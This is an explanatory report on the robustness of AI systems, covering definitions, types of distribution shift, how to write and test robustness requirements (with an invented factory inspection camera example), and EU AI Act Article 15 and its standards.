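# Robustness of AI Systems: Definitions, Engineering Methods and Requirements by Application

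## What robustness means for an AI system

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep its performance within a stated tolerance when specified conditions change. These conditions may include the camera that takes the images, the hospital that supplies the patients, the wording of a request or the intent of the person who sends it. Engineers care about robustness because systems that do well in development often do worse in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) collect several cases in *Beyond generalization*. One model for diagnosing pneumonia got part of its accuracy from hooks visible at the edges of the X-ray images. Another graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many of the photographs that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. In a third case, researchers disabled the motion detection of self-driving cars by placing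 a coloured patch in the scene.

The word "robustness" has no settled meaning. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues analysed 560 papers in *A.I. Robustness* (2022) and concluded that the notion was "ill-defined". Freiesleben and Grote looked for the term in the indexes of three standard machine-learning textbooks and found it in none.

### Training, testing and deployment

Most work on robustness concerns supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input, such as an X-ray image, with the correct answer, called a label. A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, often a neural network, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures each error, and training reduces the average loss. A model that outputs a category is called a classifier. The measurable properties of an input, such as the brightness of a pixel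 or a patient's age, are called its features.

A model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting. To guard against it, developers randomly split their data into three non-overlapping parts. They fit the model on the training data and use the validation data to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the training algorithm does not adjust itself. They keep the test data out of both steps and use them to estimate how often the model will be wrong on new cases. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, define a model's correctness as the probability that its output equals the true label for an input from future data. Because future data are not available, developers estimate this probability by the model's accuracy, which is the share of test examples it gets right.

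The software-quality reference site arc42 points out that "performance" in AI means how well a system does its task, whereas software engineers usually mean how fast a program runs. Accuracy is one measure of AI performance. Others are recall (which doctors call sensitivity), the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

The test score predicts performance in use only under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that every example in training, testing and use is drawn independently from the same statistical source. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, data from another source are out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. Splitting the data at random makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either resemble the data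 the model will receive in use. If hooks mark the pneumonia cases in the training images, they also mark them in the test images, and a model that relies on the hooks gets a high test score. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use is a spurious correlation. Clinicians' handwritten notes on X-ray images can have the same effect, because new images don't have them.

### A definition in four parts

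Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts. They argue that the everyday usage, which treats robustness as a property of a single thing, such as a coffee machine that rarely breaks, leaves too much unspecified.

- The target is whatever has to stay stable, usually the model's performance in deployment.
- The modifier is whatever changes.
- The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count.
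- The tolerance is the largest change in the target that the user will accept.

Their formula puts the four together. The target T is robust to the modifier M, in the domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between the target before and after the change. The expression do(M) = m, from the mathematics of causation, means that someone sets M to the value m, rather than selecting cases in which M already has that value. For example, suppose a hospital has one scanner in its outpatient clinic and another in its emergency department. If a classifier does worse on images from the emergency department, the cause may be the scanner or the sicker patients. To learn what effect the scanner has, a tester needs images of the same patients from both machines, or some way of adjusting for the differences between the patients.

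A classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The target is accuracy, which is 92% on the scanner that produced the training images. The modifier is the scanner, the domain consists of three other scanner models that the hospital group owns, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. Accuracy on these three scanners is 91%, 90% and 86%, which means drops of 1, 2 and 6 points. The third drop exceeds the tolerance, so the classifier is not robust in this domain. The average drop of 3 points would have passed, but the formula has to hold for every m. The unchanged classifier would become robust if the group sold the third scanner, which would remove it from the domain, or if the doctors could accept a loss of 6 points. The acceptable loss depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical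 decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Under a literal reading of the formula, an improvement also counts as a failure, because 97% accuracy on a new scanner differs from the baseline by 5 points. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, avoid this by requiring only that the changes not push performance below a permitted level. Zhang and colleagues measure the signed difference between correctness before and after a perturbation, which is the performance drop that most testers report.

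The target need not be average performance. It can be the output for one single input, and then the definition takes a form that is common in research on attacks. A classifier h is locally robust at an input x if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ.

The modifier is now the input, the domain is every input within a distance δ of x, and the tolerance is zero. Researchers choose the distance measure to suit the threat. For an image, it may be the largest change to any one pixel, the number of altered pixels or the Euclidean distance. A standard on formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives a similar example with rotation, in which a network that correctly classifies an image as a car should also classify as a car every version of that image rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this property applies only to that image and those rotations of it.

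### The ISO/IEC wording

In a technical report on neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2021) called an AI system robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". A note in the report lists hardware failure among these circumstances, although the report deals mainly with changes in the input. ISO/IEC (2025) repeats the wording in a draft standard on statistical methods, which was still under development in June 2026 and listed at the close of voting.

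No finite number of passed tests can confirm that a system maintains its level of performance under all circumstances, because the next circumstance may break it. The claim is also too easy to refute. A chest X-ray classifier will fail on photographs of kitchens, but that failure is irrelevant to a hospital. Freiesleben and Grote cite the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory for the general point that every model's performance drops on some deployment distributions. The claim also specifies no tolerance, so if accuracy falls from 92.0% to 91.9%, the system has not strictly maintained its level of performance, and a tester has no stated grounds to ignore the difference.

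Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find the same gaps when they try to make the intuitive definition precise. On that definition, a model is robust when small changes in input cause only small changes in output. This leaves open which changes count, which aspect of performance must be stable, and how stable it must be, and they find that each answer depends on the use case. They separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", which correspond to the target and the modifier. The gaps concern them because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or thresholds, so a company that has only the general definition must guess what it has to show.

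ISO/IEC's documents supply much of what its one-line definition leaves out. The 2021 report calls the evaluation of robustness "case-specific", and the 2023 standard describes robustness as "inseparable from the domain" in which the network operates. The 2025 draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain and the type of robustness in question, and to set a threshold before the test. Anyone who follows these procedures ends up with something close to the four-part definition. The phrase "under any circumstances" is best read as a statement of scope, broad enough to fit every kind of AI system, and a builder should not copy it into a specification.

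Several recent definitions include the limits in the definition. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines robustness with regard to circumstances that the developer specifies in advance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) refers to reliable performance "under specified changes" in the input data. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require a robustness claim to identify the object under assessment, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. Naming the object is a useful addition to the four parts because a claim about a model is narrower than a claim about a whole system, which also contains data pipelines, outside services and hardware that can fail. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues also stress that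 evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. For example, a classifier that stays accurate under added random noise may still lose accuracy in fog.

### Kinds of change

Researchers have names for the most common changes. In the table, X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels and P for a probability distribution.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example for a chest X-ray classifier |
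|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X). What a given input implies about the label, P(Y given X), stays the same. | The hospital opens a geriatric ward, and more of the images show elderly patients. |
| Label shift | The frequency of each label, P(Y). The inputs that belong to each label look as they did before. | An outbreak raises the share of infected patients from 5% to 30%. |
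| Concept shift | The relation between input and label, P(Y given X). | A new variant affects the lungs differently, and an old sign of infection stops being one. |
| Corruption | The quality of the input, without any malice. | The patient moves and the image blurs. |
| Adversarial example | The input, through deliberate alteration. | Someone adds a pattern too faint to see, and the classifier reports disease in a healthy lung. |
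| Model-induced shift | The data, because people respond to the model. | The hospital uses the classifier for triage, and some high-risk patients go elsewhere. |

The categories overlap because covariate, label and concept shift are named for the part of the data distribution that has changed, while the other three are named for a cause. For example, a new scanner that produces grainier images causes a covariate shift, which a tester may well simulate with a corruption. The alteration in an adversarial example can be smaller than the noise in an ordinary image and do far more damage, because an attacker chooses it for its effect on the model, while noise is random.

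Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because the probability that a patient with a given X-ray has the disease, P(Y given X), can change under both. When an outbreak causes label shift by making the disease more common, this probability rises, but infected lungs look the same as before. Label shift is the easier of the two to repair. If developers can estimate the new frequency of the disease, they can adjust the model's output probabilities by arithmetic. Under concept shift, the model has learned a relation that no longer holds, and it needs new labelled data. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020 and call it label shift. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell had become less common among the infected. This changed the link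 between symptoms and disease, which is usually called concept shift. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for cases in which the relationships between variables change over time.

### Inside and outside the intended domain

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the range of inputs the developers built the system for. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside that range. The draft illustrates both with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, a cheap microphone, a damaged audio file and rare words borrowed from English are all in-domain. Austrian German is outside the domain because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ.

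The boundary can also depend on the proportions of different inputs. If the developers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the actual speakers are men, the draft treats the new mix as a robustness concern even though the system was built for both groups. The draft counts adversarial robustness as in-domain, on the reasoning that an adversarial example is a slightly altered version of a normal input.

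The two kinds of result need different responses. A failure on background noise is a defect, because the system was meant to handle noise. A failure on Austrian German helps users judge what would happen if they used the system in Vienna. It may also be a reason to build a detector that recognises such inputs and hands them to a person. The draft accepts this as a route to robustness too, in which case the tester assesses how well the detector works.

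ISO/IEC defines "out-of-distribution" relative to the intended domain, whereas most machine-learning papers define it relative to the training data. The two boundaries can differ. For example, a driving system may be intended for day and night although its developers collected video only by day. Night scenes are then inside the intended domain but outside the training distribution, which is particularly risky because the system is expected to handle scenes it was not trained on. The ISO/IEC draft mixes the two usages, since its passage on in-domain assessment describes robustness to distribution shift, which is measured against the training data. A report on test results should therefore state both the intended domain and the training distribution.

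### Whether a bad model can be robust

Definitions of robustness differ on whether a robust model must also perform well. Adhikarla and colleagues hold that "robustness is orthogonal to performance", so a model with very poor scores in both training and testing can still count as robust if its performance is consistent. Most other accounts assume that the model already performs well. Tamponi and colleagues assume a fully trained and tested system with established performance under standard conditions. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC has robustness "build on an existing property of performance". Ben Braiek and Khomh consider good results on in-distribution data necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

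A classifier can be robust by these measures and still be useless. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients have a disease and a classifier answers "no disease" for every image. It never detects a case, but its accuracy is 95% on the original scanner and on any other, so the performance drop is zero. It also meets the condition for local robustness at every image and for every distance δ, because its output never changes. Its accuracy changes only when the share of sick patients changes. If an outbreak raises that share to 30 in 100, accuracy falls to 70%, but recall does not drop because it was already zero.

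The four-part formula does not exclude this classifier either. Freiesleben and Grote concede that their concept applies to any model. They treat adequate performance under ordinary conditions as a separate requirement, without which they think an analysis of robustness is not meaningful. The two camps therefore differ little in their mathematics and mainly disagree about whether the word "robust" should imply a minimum standard of performance. Measuring robustness separately from performance lets a tester see whether a new training method made a model more stable or merely better overall. Effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, serves that purpose. In a contract or a safety case, however, using "robust" to mean only consistent is dangerous, because readers will assume that the system works.

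Comparing two usable models leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a change of scanner lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 88% and another's from 80% to 79%. With a tolerance of 3 points, only the weaker model is robust, but a patient on the new scanner is better off with the stronger one. A requirement can avoid this result by setting a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum drop. If the minimum accuracy is 85%, the weaker model no longer passes. The constant classifier, which is 95% accurate on every scanner, still passes unless the requirement also sets a minimum for recall, which is zero for that classifier.

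A model that always gives the same answer also fails to respond to changes that matter. The 2023 ISO/IEC standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. A useful model needs both, so that it ignores a speck of dust on the image but responds to a shadow on the lung. One test in the 2025 draft adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a sentiment classifier becomes more confident that the text is positive. A constant classifier fails this test, but it passes a weaker version that the draft also allows, in which confidence must not fall by more than a set amount.

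### Neighbouring terms

Generalization, in its basic sense, is good performance on new data from the same source as the training data, whereas robustness concerns performance when conditions change. Some researchers use the term "out-of-distribution generalization", which is closer to robustness, but Freiesleben and Grote object that it does not specify which distributions a model should cope with or how large a drop in performance would count as failure.

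Reliability is broader than robustness and means a system's ability to do its job under stated conditions over a period of time. ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems lists robustness as one component of reliability.

Uncertainty estimates describe how uncertain a prediction or performance figure is. They weight each scenario by its probability, whereas robustness gives every scenario in the domain the same weight. If a classifier fails on one rare scanner, its expected performance across the hospital group hardly changes, but it is not robust in a domain that includes that scanner. Uncertainty estimates are often more useful for individual cases, where a doctor can disregard a prediction marked as doubtful.

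Security means protecting a system from people who want to harm or exploit it. Zhang and colleagues treat low robustness as one of several causes of insecurity, because an attacker can also steal a model by copying its answers, without perturbing any inputs.

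## Writing a robustness requirement

A robustness requirement fills in the four parts of the definition for one particular system. It also specifies what should happen when conditions leave the intended domain. The work has six steps:

1. Describe the operating domain by its attributes.
2. List the perturbations, working down from that description and up from failures in the field.
3. Give each perturbation a range and a likelihood.
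4. State how the output should respond.
5. Set the tolerance before testing.
6. Name the fallback outside the domain.

An invented example illustrates each step. A factory makes steel trim rings for kitchen taps. A camera above the conveyor belt photographs every ring, and a classifier passes or rejects it. Any scratch longer than 2 mm counts as a defect. The line produces 10,000 rings a day, about 100 of them defective. Inspectors recheck every rejected ring by hand.

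### Describing the domain and its perturbations

An attribute is a property of the input or its surroundings that someone can measure or sort into categories. In its 2025 draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC suggests describing the data by normal ranges, expected distributions, available categories, format, missing values and noise. For the ring camera, the attributes include the ring's diameter (40 to 60 mm), its finish (brushed or polished), the lighting, image blur and the lens model. A range of 700 to 1,300 lux (the unit of illumination) is more useful than "good light", because a cheap sensor can check whether the lighting in the factory is still within the domain.

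ISO/IEC recommends a top-down search for perturbations at the start of a project. The team breaks the domain into parts and works out how each can vary. For a self-driving car, the parts might be weather, lighting and road conditions. For the ring camera, this search turns up ageing lamps, sunlight through the roof windows and replacement lenses. A bottom-up search starts from failures in the field. Maintenance records for an older camera might show that vibration from a nearby press loosened its mount and blurred the images, which few people would guess from a description of the belt. A team needs both searches, because the first misses whatever the team fails to imagine and the second finds only problems that have already happened and been noticed. AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that providers also consider reasonably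 foreseeable misuse. For example, an operator might run a different product past the camera.

ISO/IEC asks for the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation, with a justification. Likelihood is worth adding, because the team needs it to calculate average performance and to estimate how often the fallback will interrupt production. Duration matters too, because a passing shadow affects a few rings but a dim lamp can affect every ring for a month.

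### Stating the expected behaviour

The 2025 draft distinguishes four properties that a requirement can specify: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

Stability means the output does not change under the perturbation. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a tester adds random web addresses to the end of social media posts and checks that the system's output for each post stays the same. The ring camera should likewise give the same result for a ring at 700 lux as at 1,000.

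Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the medical word for recall, concerns how far the output moves. It suits systems that output a number. If f(x) is the output for an input x, a sensitivity requirement can take the form

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in the range of the perturbation,

where ε is the largest change that the requirement allows. AESIA's example is an insulin pump, which has to keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Those limits form a fixed band. A builder would probably also want a limit of the kind in the formula, so that a small error in the glucose sensor cannot move the dose from one end of the band to the other.

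Relevance means that the output depends on the right parts of the input. When the camera rejects a ring, a map of the influential pixels should highlight the scratch and not the part number beside it. Checking for relevance could expose the pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edge of the X-ray. But relevance is hard to turn into a pass mark. ISO/IEC warns that each analysis is valid for only one input and that a person has to interpret it, so generalising from a few cases amplifies that person's bias. AESIA adds that two valid models can rely on different features.

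Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, such as robots, where each output affects the next input. A reachability requirement specifies the states that the system must reach or avoid. For example, a warehouse robot must reach the loading bay and never enter the pedestrian lane. This cannot be tested on single images, because a steering error too small to matter in one frame can build up over a hundred frames. ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the space of possible outputs is small enough to cover with many sequences, since a sample can easily miss a rare sequence that ends in the pedestrian lane.

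#### When the output should change

A stability requirement is correct only if the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. A photograph of a car still shows a car after a 5-degree rotation, but a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a classifier that still answers "6" is wrong. The same perturbation can change the right answer in one task but not in another. A change in colour should not affect a system that counts tomatoes, but it should affect one that judges whether they are ripe.

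AESIA's worked example for a system that detects false complaints shows how easily a tester can overlook changes in meaning. The tester creates variants of each complaint by changing 5% of its words at random, using a general Spanish vocabulary, and then studies how the system responds. A 200-word complaint would have ten changes. Most will do no harm, but one might turn "he took my phone" into "he returned my phone". A tester who counts every changed verdict as a failure would then penalise the system for responding correctly to the new meaning. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the variants and remove or relabel those whose meaning has changed.

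A good robustness requirement states which changes must not affect the output and which must. The ring camera's result must stay the same when the light, the blur or the lens varies within its range, and it must change from "pass" to "reject" when a scratch grows from 1 mm to 3 mm. To test the response to scratches, the factory can photograph a ring, lengthen its scratch and photograph it again. The two photographs form what ISO/IEC calls a minimal pair, which is two examples that differ only in the property under test.

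### Average, worst-group and worst-case requirements

An average requirement limits the average loss of performance across conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A worst-group requirement applies the limit to each condition separately, as the four-part definition does when its target is accuracy on each scanner. A worst-case requirement applies to every input in the range, as in the definition of local robustness.

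Suppose a factory has 20 identical lines and one of them receives an unsuitable lens. Recall, the share of defective rings that the classifier finds, is 98% on 19 lines and 60% on the line with the new lens. Average recall drops by only 1.9 points, to 96.1%, but that one line lets through 40 defective rings a day. In practice, the lens stays on that line for years and the same customer receives all the bad rings. Averaging would do less harm if each ring were inspected through a randomly chosen lens. A worst-group requirement is the better choice whenever a condition persists or keeps affecting the same people. ISO/IEC's draft similarly requires assessing each part of the domain against its own threshold.

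The amount of testing needed to show compliance rises steeply from one type of requirement to the next. If recall is near 98%, estimating it to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 750 defective rings, which the line produces in seven or eight days. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of rings needed. A requirement on average performance needs one such sample, provided the sample reflects the real mix of conditions.

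A worst-group requirement needs a sample for every condition. The ring camera must handle six conditions: two extremes of light, one extreme of blur and three replacement lenses. Combining each extreme of light with each lens, all at maximum blur, adds six more, and normal operation brings the total to 13. The factory can photograph the same 750 defective rings under every condition, but it still needs 9,750 images of them, plus images of good rings. This plan also assumes that performance is worst at the ends of each range, so a careful tester adds some points in between.

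No number of test photographs can prove that a system meets a worst-case requirement over a continuous range, and even a small discrete range is too large to test exhaustively. If each pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image may brighten by one step, darken by one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 4,772 digits. The builder needs a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers them all. Such a proof is available only for perturbations that someone can express as a formula. An added brightness value is easy to express this way, but the effect of an unfamiliar lens is not. A proof is worth the effort where an attacker will search for the one input that fails, or where a single failure is unacceptable.

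AESIA asks for more verification than most providers can do. Its guide says that providers of high-risk systems must verify both local properties and global ones, which hold with certainty over all valid inputs. But in the guide's example of a system for employee promotions, the provider finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical tests instead.

### Setting the tolerance and the fallback

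The best basis for a tolerance is the consequence of an error. Suppose the ring factory's customer accepts an average of six defective rings a day over any week. Under normal conditions the classifier finds 98 of the 100 defective rings, so two get through. The customer would accept four more, so recall may fall by 4 points, to 94%. The limit on rejecting good rings comes from the inspectors' time, since they can recheck 500 rings a day. If the classifier rejects all 100 defective rings, the inspectors have time for 400 good ones, or about 4% of the 9,900 good rings that the line makes. Without this second limit, a classifier could meet the requirement by rejecting every ring.

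ISO/IEC requires a team to set a threshold before testing, taking account of the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. If the team has no threshold when the project starts, it must set one during design from a baseline measurement. This is practical, but the team may be tempted to choose a number that the model already meets. AESIA's method has six steps, from setting objectives through planning and conducting experiments to a decision. It has a similar weakness, because a provider whose system falls short may go back and add metrics or rethink the experiments. A team that does this should keep the old threshold on record, justify the new one by the consequences of an error, and test again on fresh data.

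The fallback needs a trigger and enough capacity. Recital 75 of the AI Act gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. ISO/IEC also accepts handing over to a person. In the ring factory, the inspectors can check only 5% of a day's production, so a handover would not work for long and the belt has to stop.

### The finished requirement for the inspection camera

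The table divides the 4 points among the three perturbations because a dim lamp, a loose mount and a new lens can occur together. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Normal state | Range and likelihood | Largest drop in recall | Reason for the range | Reason for the tolerance | Fallback outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the ring | 1,000 lux | 700 to 1,300 lux. Dim for about a month before each lamp change, bright on some 30 summer afternoons a year. | 1 point | The factory replaces lamps that have lost 30% of their output. Sunlight adds at most 300 lux. | The camera's automatic exposure can correct most of the change, so a larger loss would suggest a fault in the model. | A light sensor stops the belt. |
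| Blur | 1 pixel | Up to 3 pixels. About twice a year, for up to a month, until maintenance staff tighten the mount. | 2 points | Three pixels is the worst blur in the maintenance records. The narrowest scratch that matters is 4 pixels wide. | Blur destroys detail that software cannot fully restore, so it gets half of the 4 points. | The camera measures the blur on a printed mark and stops the belt. |
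| Replacement lens | Original model | Three approved models with magnification within 2% of the original. One change every two years. | 1 point | These are the models that the supplier still sells. | A new lens stays for years, and the factory can easily refuse one that performs badly. | The belt will not start until a technician confirms an approved model. |
| All three together | As above | Every combination within the ranges. Rare, but it can last for weeks. | 4 points | The three causes are independent of one another. | Six missed rings a day is the customer's limit. | The belt stops. |

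In every row, recall must also stay at or above 94%, and the classifier may reject at most 4% of the good rings. The combined row needs its own test because the combined loss may differ from the sum of the three separate losses. For example, the camera lengthens its exposure in dim light, so the same vibration causes more blur.

The factory can change the ranges as well as the model. If the customer reduced its limit to four defective rings a day, only 2 points would remain to share out. The factory could look for a better classifier. It could also narrow the ranges by building a cover to keep out the sun, replacing lamps earlier or checking the mount every week, and some of these measures may cost less than retraining.

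### Duties over the life of the system

A requirement written at the start of a project can go out of date, so the ISO/IEC draft sets duties for each stage of a system's life.

| Stage | Duty in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specify the robustness objectives, the metrics and the perturbations. Set and justify the thresholds. |
| Design and development | Describe the data. Set new thresholds for any new risks. |
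| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold. Test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. |
| Deployment | Check that a change of hardware, software or numerical precision does not break the thresholds. |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data from current use and test them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. |
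| Continuous validation, for systems that keep learning | Test each updated network on both the new and the previous data distribution, and keep the results. |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original validation. Document how the network and the domain have changed. |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment, which can help the designers of the next system (a recommendation only). |

Changes made for deployment are easy to overlook. A team may test the ring classifier on a large computer, then compress it to run on a chip inside the camera by using fewer digits in each calculation. The compressed version can classify borderline scratches differently, so the earlier test results do not automatically apply to it.

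AESIA also assigns work to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider supplies a way to observe any degradation beyond the documented limits, and the deployer's staff need enough training to recognise it and report it to the provider. If the provider can no longer meet a documented guarantee, AESIA expects it to correct the documentation and notify the deployers.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

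The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain them consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The provider must also take technical and organisational measures to make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to do so. Systems that continue to learn need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit its vulnerabilities, with measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data where appropriate.

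Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no method of measurement, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A single threshold would make little sense for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but without one, each provider has to justify its own. A table like the one for the ring camera, with a reason beside every number, is a sensible way to do that.

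The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, does not include any change to Article 15 in its list of main changes.

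The ring camera would probably fall outside Article 15. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the regulation's recitals exclude systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects" of quality control. A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand does have a safety function, but the amendment treats machinery separately. The Commission must add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

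### The European robustness standard

Harmonised standards are meant to translate Article 15 into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal references such a standard, systems that comply with it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Commission, authorities must then prove otherwise. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, one of which is robustness.

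Work on the harmonised standards is late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on the provider's quality management, and the others were still under development.

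The robustness standard is at an early stage. In December 2025, AESIA still expected prEN 18229-2 to cover both accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists that document under the title "Transparency". The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists "Part 5: Robustness" as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026. Accuracy became a separate Part 4 at DIN on the same day. In late August, the project page for Part 5 listed no draft. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were already out for public consultation in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

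The legal dates do not depend on this work. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission proposed linking them to the availability of standards, but that the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Work on Part 5 began 16 months before the first of these dates, whereas the quality management standard took more than three years from request to publication. Providers of Annex III systems should therefore plan to write and defend their own robustness requirements. They can use the ISO/IEC draft and AESIA's guide, but neither provides a presumption of conformity.

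## Testing a model under distribution shift

To check a robustness requirement, a tester needs data from the conditions it covers. An ordinary test set, split at random from the same dataset as the training data, usually lacks those conditions. Testers can hold back whole sites or periods from training, collect new examples, or alter existing ones. Data from a held-out site contain real changes, but usually several at once, so the cause of a drop in performance is hard to find. An altered image isolates one cause but may not resemble any image the model will process in use.

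### Held-out sites, devices and periods

A tester can find out how a model will do at a new hospital by keeping all of one hospital's data out of training and testing on that data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten public datasets for testing models in this general way. One contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Another contains wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps (cameras triggered by heat or motion). A third uses satellite images from before 2013 for training and images from 2016 onwards for testing. The table shows results for five of the datasets, all from models with standard training.

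| Task | New in the test set | Measure | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Name the animal species | Camera traps | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classify land use | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Find heads of wheat | Countries | Average accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Complete program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

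Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

The size of each gap depends on the comparison score. The wheat models were trained on images of European fields and tested on images from other parts of the world, including North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes it harder to detect. If the new fields are harder, even a model trained on them would score poorly, and comparing scores on the new fields with scores on European fields would overstate the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of both kinds of field and tested both models on the new fields. The 13.7-point gap between them is the loss that training data from the new regions could recover. They did not train a second model in this way for the tumour images. The 93.2% was measured at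 the hospitals in the training set, so some of that 22.9-point gap may reflect harder images at the new hospital.

Both comparisons are useful. Someone deciding whether to install the model at a new hospital mainly needs its score there. The comparison with a mixed training set helps in deciding whether to pay for labelled data from that hospital.

WILDS cannot show how often a new site causes a large drop in performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops. They left out several other shifts where the drop was modest, including some in product reviews over time. A single held-out hospital is also only one example of a new hospital. If the data come from five hospitals, a tester can train five models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and report all five results. When Koh and colleagues trained the tumour model several times with the same method,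 its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so a test of one trained model does not cover the next version.

### Newly collected replicas

A replica is a new test set that researchers collect by repeating the procedure behind an old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a replica of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the main benchmark for image classifiers in the 2010s. They took new photographs from the same website and a similar period and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The replica, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

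To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the sources they come from. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which arises when developers tune their models on the test set until they score better on it than they would on new data from the same source. The second is the effect of differences between the sources. The third is sampling error, which is only about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images.

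The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older models did, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. An adaptivity gap would have been largest for the newest models, because their developers had the most earlier results on the original images to build on. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original images.

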